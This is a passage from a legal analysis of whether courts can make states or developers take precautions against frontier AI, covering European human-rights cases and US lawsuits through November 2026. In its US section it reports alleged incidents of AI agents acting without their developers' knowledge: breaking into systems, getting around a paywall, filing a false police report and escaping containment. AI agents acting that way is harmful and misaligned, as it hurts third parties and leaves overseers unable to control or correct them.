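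This would matter under the German test, because a claimant would not be relying on a lone outsider and the government could not answer that established science rules out the danger. If experts are discussing an intelligible way for the disaster to happen, the state has to investigate early and take suitable precautions.

AI companies' public warnings about their products also change the answer to Johnson's question about bias. CERN's physicists had an interest in saying that their machine was safe, whereas a company that calls its product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest. Some critics reply that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, or invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. A judge could compare the warnings with the company's internal test results and emails.

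But these warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. The one-sentence statement does not explain how a model would kill people, and the German court wanted an account that others could test. The statement also covers AI in general, and the same executives release new models because they consider those models safe enough. A claimant who wants to stop one training run would therefore have to show what is dangerous about that model. And because experts disagree about the worst outcomes, a cautious tribunal could reject the claim, as the Committee did with the Tahitians' claim.

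A case about a narrower danger that the developer has measured, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks, would look more like Kalkar. Nobody would dispute the hazard, so the parties would argue about whether the safeguards were good enough.

Even then, a German claimant would probably not get an order to stop. The government could point to the AI Act, and the claimant would have to show that it was wholly unsuitable or far too weak. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies its own tests for the right to life. In the United States, claimants who sue the developers, as in the San Francisco case, avoid one of Wagner's problems, because a court order would bind the people who control the technology. They still have to persuade a judge that the harm is more than speculative, but a defendant's own warning is better evidence of that than anything Wagner had.

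## Does the right to life oblige states to regulate frontier AI?

The collider's opponents wanted judges to stop a machine, but a claimant worried about AI could instead ask them to make the government write binding rules for its developers. The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires such rules. The European Court of Human Rights had not ruled directly on AI by January 2026, so the best guide to how it would treat their argument is its judgments on other dangers, including a gas explosion at a rubbish tip.

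### The argument and its weak points

The argument runs like this:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely that is, and experts disagree about whether the threat exists at all.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law, and it applies beyond the environment.
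3. The principle obliges states to act. It does more than give them permission.
4. The right to life includes a duty to prevent foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies.
5. States must therefore regulate AI that might cause extinction.

The claim about extinction relies mostly on the worries of AI researchers. In a 2022 survey, over a third of respondents thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The law professor John McGinnis replies that AI's benefits are certain and the threat is not, so regulators should wait until they know more. One answer to McGinnis is "The proof, we fear, will kill us," which Vanuatu's ambassador said at climate talks in 1991, when the science of warming was less settled.

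That is a good reason not to wait for proof, but a court would still want some evidence. The German judges in the collider case asked for an account of the disaster that others could test. The example of a system that is told to minimise human suffering and concludes that it should kill everyone shows that the danger is conceivable, but not that any model in development poses it.

The status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks it applies only to the environment. Supporters of a wider principle point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to EU judges who have extended it to health and consumer safety. The critics seem right about international law as a whole. But a claimant in Strasbourg can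 largely avoid the problem, because the European Court of Human Rights has used precaution to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights since *Tătar v. Romania* in 2009, a case about a gold-processing plant that used cyanide.

Whether the precautionary principle requires states to act is harder to settle. James Crawford, a leading international lawyer, wrote that it can be understood as justifying regulation. This weaker reading helps governments that want to regulate AI but fear a trade dispute, since the WTO's appeal judges accepted in 2001 that a state may rely on a respected minority scientific opinion. The argument for a duty to act relies on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held in 2011 that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". One version of this argument would also make developers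 prove that their models are safe before selling them, but its proponents admit that it lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar reversal of the burden of proof in 2010.

Critics also say that precaution has no logical stopping point, because regulation creates risks too. If a safety rule delayed a model that would have found a new antibiotic, some patients who might have lived would die. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this criticism, but he makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He also wants governments to choose the cheapest effective precaution, which would favour testing models over banning them.

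The right-to-life argument is based mainly on General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2019 interpretation of the right. Under this interpretation, states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and can violate the right even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, explained that states have to deal with the causes and cannot wait until the last minute.

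General Comment 36 is influential but not binding, and it expressly endorses precaution only for environmental dangers. The Committee also applied it cautiously in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint about rising seas by people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait. The Committee considered harm 10 to 15 years away, which supports the claim that a threat need not be imminent. But it found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It did find that Australia had violated their rights to home and family life and to their culture. A government could similarly argue that even if the danger from AI is foreseeable, there is still time to deal with it.

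The professors deliberately leave open what the regulation should contain. A legislator could decide that, but a judge would have to know which precaution the state had failed to take.

### Three Strasbourg cases

The strictest test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' 1998 judgment in *Osman v. The United Kingdom*. Paul Paget-Lewis, a London teacher, had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In 1988 he shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family said the police had missed many chances to stop him.

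In Osman v United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights held that if the police know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person or people, they must do all that can reasonably be expected of them to prevent it. The court rejected the British government's view that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach this duty, but said that the duty must not place an impossible burden on the authorities. The Osmans lost because the court found no point at which the police should have known that the family was in immediate danger. It also found that the steps the police had failed to take, such as searching the home of the teacher who attacked the family, might have achieved nothing.

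English judges have since called the degree of risk that *Osman* requires "very high", according to Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022). A claim based on the risk of human extinction from AI would fall far short of that standard, because the risk is not tied to a particular victim or time.

The European Court of Human Rights requires less to find a violation when the danger comes from a hazardous activity. Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with his family in a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 an expert report warned that methane could build up at the tip and explode. The city did nothing about the gas, and on 28 April 1993 an explosion killed nine of his relatives. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found that Turkey had violated the right to life.

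The court held that a state must regulate a dangerous activity according to its particular risks. The rules must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must require the people in charge to take practical precautions. This duty protects everyone the activity might endanger, so the state must act even before it knows who is at risk. The court normally gives governments wide latitude in difficult technical matters, but in this case it found that a gas-extraction system would have been an effective precaution at a reasonable cost.

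Turkey also failed to respond properly to the deaths. A criminal court gave two mayors suspended fines worth about €9.70 each, for negligence in office rather than for endangering life.

The duty covers private activities as well as public ones. The court has applied it to waste sites, nuclear tests and a reservoir in a region prone to typhoons. A claimant would have to persuade the court to extend the duty to frontier AI.

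The newest case extends the state's duty to cover harm from many private sources. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and residents illegally buried and burned waste in an area near Naples known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires", which covers 90 municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988, and a parliamentary inquiry reported rising cancer rates in 1996, but systematic measures began only in December 2013.

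In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Italian government argued that nobody had proved that pollution from waste caused any particular claimant's illness. The European Court of Human Rights considered such proof unnecessary. The risk was serious, genuine and ascertainable, and the court treated it as imminent because the claimants had lived with the pollution for years. It reasoned that if uncertainty about the pollution's exact effects released a state from its duty, a state could avoid the duty by not investigating. According to Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025), the court found unanimously that Italy had violated the right to life.

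Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, notes that this was the first pollution case in which the court found a violation of the right to life, although it had reasoned similarly in earlier cases about private life. She also stresses that the judgment followed decades of state inaction.

AI claimants can use the ruling to argue that a government must investigate a danger before anyone can measure it, but it helps them less with claims about extinction. Everyone accepted that dioxins and heavy metals can kill, and the uncertainty was about who had become ill because of them. Experts disagree about whether the hazard of extinction from AI exists at all. A model's measured ability to help attackers break into hospital computers is a hazard much more like the dioxins.

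### A claim against the United Kingdom

Suppose an association sues the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because no British statute regulates the training or release of frontier models.

An association challenging Britain's failure to legislate on frontier AI would have to start in a British court, which could do little. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people sue public authorities for violating the European Convention on Human Rights, but not for failing to introduce or pass legislation. Judges can also declare an existing statute incompatible with the Convention, but the association's complaint would be that there is no statute. It could not take the case to the UN Human Rights Committee either, because Britain has not accepted the committee's complaints procedure. It would have to go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

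Jurisdiction should cause little trouble. The members live in Britain and the developer's managers work in London, so Parliament could regulate them even if Google ran the training on computers elsewhere. Claims over foreign developers raise separate problems.

The association would probably lack standing. Five associations joined the Italian case, and the court rejected all their complaints. It acknowledged that they had helped to expose the dumping, but said that only people can suffer the health effects of pollution. It also refused to extend the climate exception from the Swiss women's case to pollution that affects millions, so it would probably be reluctant to extend it to a more disputed danger.

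Individual members might do better than the association. The Italians who lived in the 90 listed municipalities did not have to show that they were ill. The court rejected complaints from people outside the list for lack of evidence, though some said their towns were surrounded by listed ones. No official list identifies the people frontier AI endangers, so the association should look for people who are unusually exposed to a particular risk. In 2024 criminals attacked the computers of a company that tested blood for London hospitals, and the delays contributed to a patient's death. A dialysis patient at one of those hospitals could argue that a model that makes such attacks easier puts him at greater risk than most people.

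*Breach.* The dialysis patient could easily prove that the government knew of the general concern. In September 2023 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The government would reply that knowing about experts' fears is different from knowing about a real risk. The court would probably agree about extinction, but the patient would have an arguable case about cyberattacks if tests had shown what the models could do and the government had seen the results.

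The judges would then ask whether Britain had responded with enough diligence. They expected five things of Italy, and Britain would have a partial answer to each:

| What the court expected of Italy | What Britain could point to |
|---|---|
| Assess the problem thoroughly | The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily |
| Manage the risks it finds | Developers' own safety promises, which the government cannot enforce |
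| Investigate the effects on people's health | Investigations into individual cyberattacks, with no general system for recording harm from AI |
| Act against the conduct that causes the danger | Criminal laws against hacking and fraud, which punish people who misuse a model but not the company that released it |
| Give people timely information about the risks | Some published research by the Institute, which need not publish its results for every model |

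The patient's best argument is that voluntary testing is not the licensing and supervision that *Öneryıldız* requires. The government would answer that states may choose how to meet their obligations, and that existing laws on crime, data protection and product safety already cover much of the danger. It would add that Italy took about 25 years to act systematically, whereas Britain set up its institute within a year of ChatGPT's release. A court might well accept this for now, but the defence would weaken if the institute reported a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway.

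To show causation under the "real prospect" test, the patient would not have to prove that a statute would have prevented an attack. But the government could cite *Osman* to argue that the measures might have achieved nothing, since criminals could switch to a rival's model. The patient would need to point to a precaution as obvious as the gas vents in Istanbul. The closest equivalent is probably a duty to fix, before release, a dangerous weakness found in testing.

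The court gave Italy unusually detailed instructions. Within two years of the judgment becoming final, Italy had to produce a comprehensive strategy, set up an independent monitoring body and create a public information platform. If the patient won, he could realistically expect at most a similar order requiring Britain to assess the risks, give supervision a legal basis and publish findings. The court would not write the statute or order DeepMind to stop training. The case would also take a long time. The Italians complained in 2014 and 2015 and won in January 2025, and the court postponed its decision on compensation.

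Britain would probably pass some kind of law to comply with a ruling against it, but it might not hurry. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2005 that Britain's ban on voting by prisoners was too broad. Successive governments resisted, and in 2018 the Committee of Ministers closed the case after small administrative changes that let a few more prisoners vote.

The association could bring one complaint in its own name, over a refusal to let it see information that the state already holds. Such a refusal can violate an association's own rights, and in *Cannavacciuolo* the court distinguished it from the Italian associations' complaint that the authorities had failed to warn their members. The association could therefore ask the government for the institute's results on a particular model and sue if the government refused. The government would cite national security and commercial secrecy,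 and might be right about some of the details. But even a partial win could give the dialysis patient the evidence he lacks.

A claim after a fatal accident would be much stronger than any of these, because the court would know what had happened and who had died. The state would have to explain which warnings it had received, investigate independently and, if officials had knowingly ignored a serious danger, consider prosecuting them.

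### Do existing rules satisfy the duty?

An EU government could defend itself against a right-to-life claim better than Britain could, because the AI Act already regulates general-purpose models. Developers must document their models. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also test it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

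The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control among the risks to analyse, so Druzin and colleagues undersell the Act when they object that it does not directly address extinction. But the Act has gaps. A developer does most of the testing itself and needs no licence before release. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

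*Öneryıldız v Turkey* shows how a claimant could answer the defence that the state already regulates AI. Turkey had safety regulations too, but the rubbish tip had breached technical standards since it opened, and the authorities had not enforced them. A claimant in Paris or Berlin would therefore do better to challenge a failure of enforcement, such as the Commission ignoring a serious incident it knew about, than the text of the EU AI Act. But the EU is not a party to the ECHR, so the claimant could not sue the Commission in Strasbourg over that failure.

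The AI Act also benefits the British public in practice, since Google wants to sell the same models in the EU, but this is a weak legal defence for Britain. Parliament has no control over the Act, which the EU has already amended, and a developer could release a model in Britain but not in the EU.

The Council of Europe's AI convention gives both sides limited support, and it had not entered into force by October 2026. That month, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories, but only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Britain signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, but had not ratified.

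Britain cannot cite a treaty that is not in force as proof that it protects anyone. A claimant could still use Britain's signature against the government, because the Strasbourg court sometimes takes account of treaties that a state has not ratified when it looks for common European standards. The text would help the claimant somewhat, because it requires states to deal with the risks from private companies and to consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban. But a state that had considered a moratorium and rejected it would have met the second requirement.

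### Stretching the right to life

Some lawyers would reject even the dialysis patient's claim, because they think courts have already stretched human rights too far. General Comment 36 lists traffic accidents, malnutrition and homelessness among the conditions that may threaten life. If the right to life covers all of these and hypothetical machines too, courts cannot enforce it strictly, because no government could prevent every such death. Judges would have to defer to governments more often, and the critics worry that this deference would spread to cases like the Osmans', where the state has a precise duty to protect people from a known attacker.

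They also object that judges would be making policy. A rule on frontier models affects trade, defence and scientific research as well as safety, and the people it would burden are not in court. Elected politicians can bargain over these interests and change a rule that works badly. Judges decide a case about one claimant and one danger, and a government cannot easily undo a Strasbourg ruling.

Supporters answer that Turkey and Italy would not have been held liable if the right to life applied only when danger was certain. The court has also reserved *Osman* for cases about particular attackers and developed a separate test for dangerous activities, so a looser duty in one kind of case need not weaken the duty in the other. In the Italian case, the judges checked whether the government had found out how bad the problem was and acted in reasonable time, without telling it what to spend or which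 sites to clean first.

The objection is convincing against a court order, based on a survey of researchers, to pause AI development, but much weaker against an order to investigate a measured danger and tell the public about it. Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented alone on the climate duty in the Swiss women's case, was one of the seven judges who found against Italy.

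## US lawsuits against frontier AI developers

Americans who want protection from a dangerous model would usually have to sue its developer, rather than the government as a British patient would, because the US Constitution rarely binds companies or makes the government protect people from them. They therefore rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and nuisance, and on statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. Some state constitutions offer more protection, such as California's, whose right to privacy also binds private organisations, but the main suits against AI developers do not depend on that right.

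### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. She also sued its two founders and Google, where they had worked on similar technology.

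In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Garcia argued, among other things, that the app was a defective product. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even if it took care, but courts have usually refused to treat ideas, such as those in a novel, as products. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia could pursue this claim over the app's design choices, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas in the chatbot's replies. Conway also let claims against Google go ahead, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

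In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case before trial, together with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. Other judges can cite Conway's ruling but do not have to follow it.

The suits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, a leading model when the company released it in May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product in violation of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths.

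The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing short to launch it ahead of a rival. If a jury accepted that and awarded large damages, developers would have a financial reason to test longer before every release.

The companies changed their products while the suits were pending, but they were under other pressure too:

| Date | Change | Other pressure or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, in the week Garcia sued | Press coverage of Setzer's death |
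| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls, which it had promised a week after the Raines sued | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing that month |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots | A new California law on companion chatbots, and a Senate bill to ban them for minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI said that few people still used it |

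The third change was the most substantial, because Character.AI stopped offering teenagers the service they came for. All four changes concern how people use a model after release, and none required a developer to train its next model more slowly.

### One blocked account

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco judge for an emergency order against OpenAI (Edelson PC, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application*, 2026). She alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her, and that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she expected him to start using ChatGPT again.

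On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only stopped it from restoring access. The appeal judges in the Shell case refused to order a company to do what it was already doing, but they were ruling after a full hearing about a target years away, while Kahn had to consider a particular woman's safety over the next three weeks.

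Doe could name the man she feared and the account he would use, and a judge could order that account locked with almost no effect on anyone else. People who sue over the dangers of AI in general have none of these advantages.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety campaigner in Hawaii, had failed to get a safety law introduced in his state. In May 2025 he asked the federal court in Honolulu to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. He relied on public nuisance, product liability and negligence, and on a duty in Hawaii's constitution to protect natural resources. In his Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he agreed with a newspaper columnist who saw no realistic plan at any level of government for dealing with AI's risks.

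Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* on 17 September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing. The same court dismissed a suit over CERN's collider in 2008.

Judge Otake held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Hunt had written that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had "the potential" to worsen inequality, which Otake considered a chain of possibilities rather than an injury. The phrase "certainly impending" was central to a 2013 Supreme Court case brought by lawyers and journalists who feared that US intelligence was intercepting their calls. They lost because they could not prove the interception, whereas Big Brother Watch, with similar evidence, got a ruling on the merits from the European Court of Human Rights.

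Hunt also had no personal stake, because any harm to Hawaii's economy and culture would affect its other residents just as much. He argued that his expertise in AI safety set him apart. Otake answered that expertise does not create a personal stake in federal court, and cited a 1988 appeal that a computer expert lost for the same reason after challenging the Pentagon's readiness to launch nuclear missiles on a computer warning.

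The last ground was that an order against OpenAI would not help. If OpenAI had to leave Hawaii, a Honolulu firm that wanted to replace an accountant with ChatGPT could buy a similar model from Google or Anthropic. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market. Hunt also argued that in 2007 the Supreme Court had let Massachusetts sue the federal environmental regulator even though new rules on greenhouse gases would solve only part of the problem. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had given people a right to challenge the regulator, while no statute gave Hunt such a right against OpenAI.

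The judge let Hunt rewrite all his claims except the constitutional one. Hawaii's constitution requires "the State and its political subdivisions" to protect natural resources, and OpenAI is neither.

Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an injunction. On 9 October the court told OpenAI to respond (*Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, Mealey's, 2025). *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the company repeated its arguments that possible future harms are not an injury and that enjoining one developer would not prevent them. More facts about AI could make the harm seem more imminent, but they would not make it more particular to Hunt, and OpenAI's rivals would still operate in Hawaii.

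Otake also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a 2024 California case in which the plaintiffs had written at length about AI's risks to humanity. The judge in that case accepted that the technology might well raise grave concerns, but told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

The accountant would do better than Hunt on the first two grounds if his firm told him on Monday that ChatGPT would take over his work on Friday. But replacing a worker with software is generally legal, so he would have standing but no legal claim against OpenAI. The people most worried about frontier AI fear something that would plainly be a terrible wrong, but they lack standing to sue over it.

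### Florida v. OpenAI

State attorneys general can avoid Hunt's difficulty because statutes authorise them to sue on behalf of the public. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI contains ten claims. Four are under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Attorney General, James Uthmeier, accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. He blames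 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally for pushing GPT-4o out without enough safety review.

Under one test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. In his defective design claim, Uthmeier counts human extinction among the risks because OpenAI and Altman themselves consider it possible. But the orders he requested in June were much narrower. They would require OpenAI to obtain parental consent, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT, end the nuisance in Florida and pay money.

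OpenAI moved the case to a federal court in Fort Pierce, where it was pending in July (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Uthmeier had cited the federal law on children's online privacy only to show that breaking it was also an unfair practice under Florida law. In September the federal judge sent the case back to state court, holding that this use of a federal statute did not give her jurisdiction and that federal law had not completely taken over the field (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). This ruling, the latest reported in the case, decided only which court would hear it.

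On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that went much further than the complaint. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), it would also stop the chatbot from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

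Uthmeier's evidence included a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and an agent's access to a portal for Australian health statistics. AI agents had done all this by themselves, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). Uthmeier concluded that OpenAI could not regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

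He also argued that OpenAI could hardly object, because its leaders had publicly called for the industry to slow down. In the words of the motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company may want rules that bind all its competitors and still oppose an order that binds only itself.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The pause began eight days before the motion, so the motion did not cause it, though the incident may have strengthened Uthmeier's case.

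To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a claimant must normally show that he will probably win, that he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that damages would not be enough, and that the order serves the public interest. Florida courts usually presume irreparable harm when the state enforces a statute, which helps Uthmeier. His weak point is the link between the order he wants and his lawsuit. He sued over what ChatGPT says to people in Florida, but most of his evidence for stopping new models concerns agents that attacked computers elsewhere. OpenAI could fairly say that a court should not halt its research in California to stop a chatbot from harming teenagers in Florida. The request to keep minors off ChatGPT follows much more directly from the original claims.

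### The November suit

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The suit seeks to freeze frontier AI. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

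Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including using AI systems to improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying certain advanced systems. Artificial general intelligence means AI that at least matches people in most or all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence goes well beyond them. The first two practices take place during development, so the plaintiffs would not have to wait for a release to challenge them. They want the judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models.

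Much of the plaintiffs' case comes from statements by the defendants' own executives. They quote Altman saying in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper in which researchers accepted that AI could permanently destroy humanity. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors, made two days before the suit in papers for its stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

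These statements are useful because the company's authorised representatives made them. A court will not normally accept an outsider's newspaper quote as proof of what it asserts, because the other side cannot question the speaker, but that rule does not protect a company from its representatives' statements. The listing papers may be the best evidence, since a company that misleads investors in them can face heavy liability. But a warning to investors describes what might happen, and lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

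The plaintiffs also describe harm that had already happened. Besides the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company took days to discover, they allege that:

- AI agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico;
- an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database;
- an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police;
- another got around a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote count data.

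The plaintiffs cite press reports that developers were investigating thousands of such events. This is the largest difference from Hunt's case, because he had no comparable incidents to cite in 2025. But none of the four listed incidents killed anyone, and the plaintiffs want to stop the technology to prevent something far worse. A judge could accept all these facts and still order better containment rather than a halt.

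No defendant had responded by 13 November. California gives defendants 30 days to answer after they formally receive a complaint, so the first full defence could arrive in mid-December at the earliest.

### Why the nonprofits chose a state court

The standing rule that defeated Hunt comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits the cases federal courts may hear. State courts do not have to follow it. Hunt pointed out that Hawaii's supreme court grants standing more generously to people with expertise and long involvement in an issue, but this did not help him because he had sued in federal court.

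The San Francisco defendants could try to move the case to federal court, as OpenAI did with Florida's lawsuit. The attempt would probably fail, because the plaintiffs rely on state law and several defendants are based in California. Moving the case would also gain the companies little, because a federal judge who found that the plaintiffs lacked standing under Article III would have to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

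California's Unfair Competition Law limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Voters added this limit in 2004. Before then, anyone could sue on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used the law to extract settlements from car repair shops and other small businesses over trivial violations.

An organisation can meet this test by spending resources. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled on a suit by the state's medical association against the insurer Aetna, which had pressed doctors not to refer patients outside its network. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours dealing with the policy. The court held that staff time can count as lost money or property if the organisation spent it responding to a real threat to its mission rather than preparing the lawsuit. By contrast, the US Supreme Court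 held in 2024 that an organisation cannot create standing in federal court by spending its own money to oppose a defendant's conduct.

The four nonprofits claim that the developers made them divert resources in this way. Heat Initiative, for example, could show that employees who used to campaign about app stores now answer parents' questions about chatbots. The Alliance for Secure AI would find this harder to show because it exists to work on AI, so the companies can argue that it diverted nothing. But if one plaintiff has standing, the case can normally continue.

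The plaintiffs also have to connect their loss to the practices they want to stop. If a nonprofit's staff spend time helping parents deal with chatbots, that loss results from deployment. The nonprofit would find it harder to show what it lost because a company used AI to improve its next model, apart from the time its staff spent worrying about this and writing to politicians.

### Turning danger into an unlawful practice

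California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A claim that a practice is "unlawful" rests on a violation of some other rule. For example, if a dairy breaks a health regulation that gives customers no right to sue, a customer who lost money can still sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

No California statute prohibits building superintelligence, so the nonprofit plaintiffs must base their claims on other rules, including public nuisance. California law broadly defines a nuisance as anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public when it affects a considerable number of people. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way. The developers will probably argue that the nonprofits are using the Unfair Competition Law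 to avoid that limit.

The most helpful precedent is a case, begun in 2000, in which ten Californian cities and counties sued lead paint manufacturers. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The AI plaintiffs could use the executives' warnings as the cities used old industry documents, to prove that the companies knew of the danger.

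But lead paint was already on the walls and had poisoned children. OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reported. That overstates the rule, because courts can stop a nuisance before it begins, such as when someone is about to open an explosives store beside a school. But they want evidence that the harm is likely, and Californian judges have refused injunctions that rested only on a claimant's fears. The German court in Lliuya's case found a 1% flood risk over 30 years too small. Amodei's 25% estimate is far higher, but no one has shown how to test it.

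Cyberattacks are probably the plaintiffs' best ground, because the agents have already broken into computers and more break-ins are likely if nothing changes. But California's law against hacking generally punishes people who knowingly access a system without permission, and OpenAI's staff allegedly did not know what the agents were doing. The plaintiffs may therefore have to argue that running agents one cannot control is itself a nuisance.

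### What a win would cost the winner

The lead paint case took 19 years, so the nonprofits would need a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. A California judge deciding whether to grant one weighs the claimant's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

The judge must also normally require a bond from the claimant, to compensate the defendant if the injunction was wrongly granted. A developer forced to stop training for a year could claim billions of dollars in losses. The nonprofits could not guarantee even a small part of that, so they would need the judge to set a much lower bond. Florida has a large advantage because its courts can excuse the state from providing one.

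The order would raise practical problems besides the bond. The judge would have to define which models it covered and would need technical experts to check compliance inside five companies. By suing five developers at once, the nonprofits have answered most of Otake's point about competitors, but a weaker version of it would remain because Chinese companies and several American ones are not defendants.

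### Should a judge decide?

OpenAI told the court in Hawaii that Hunt was raising policy questions, which judges could answer only by weighing the interests of society as a whole. Otake dismissed the case without ruling on that argument. Under a similar doctrine, California judges may decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would require them to set complex economic policy that belongs to the legislature.

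The companies have good support for this argument. The state legislature considered the risk of catastrophe and chose transparency over a ban, passing a law in 2025 that requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In Florida's case, an injunction from a court in Highlands County, which has about 100,000 inhabitants, would affect ChatGPT users all over the world who cannot vote there.

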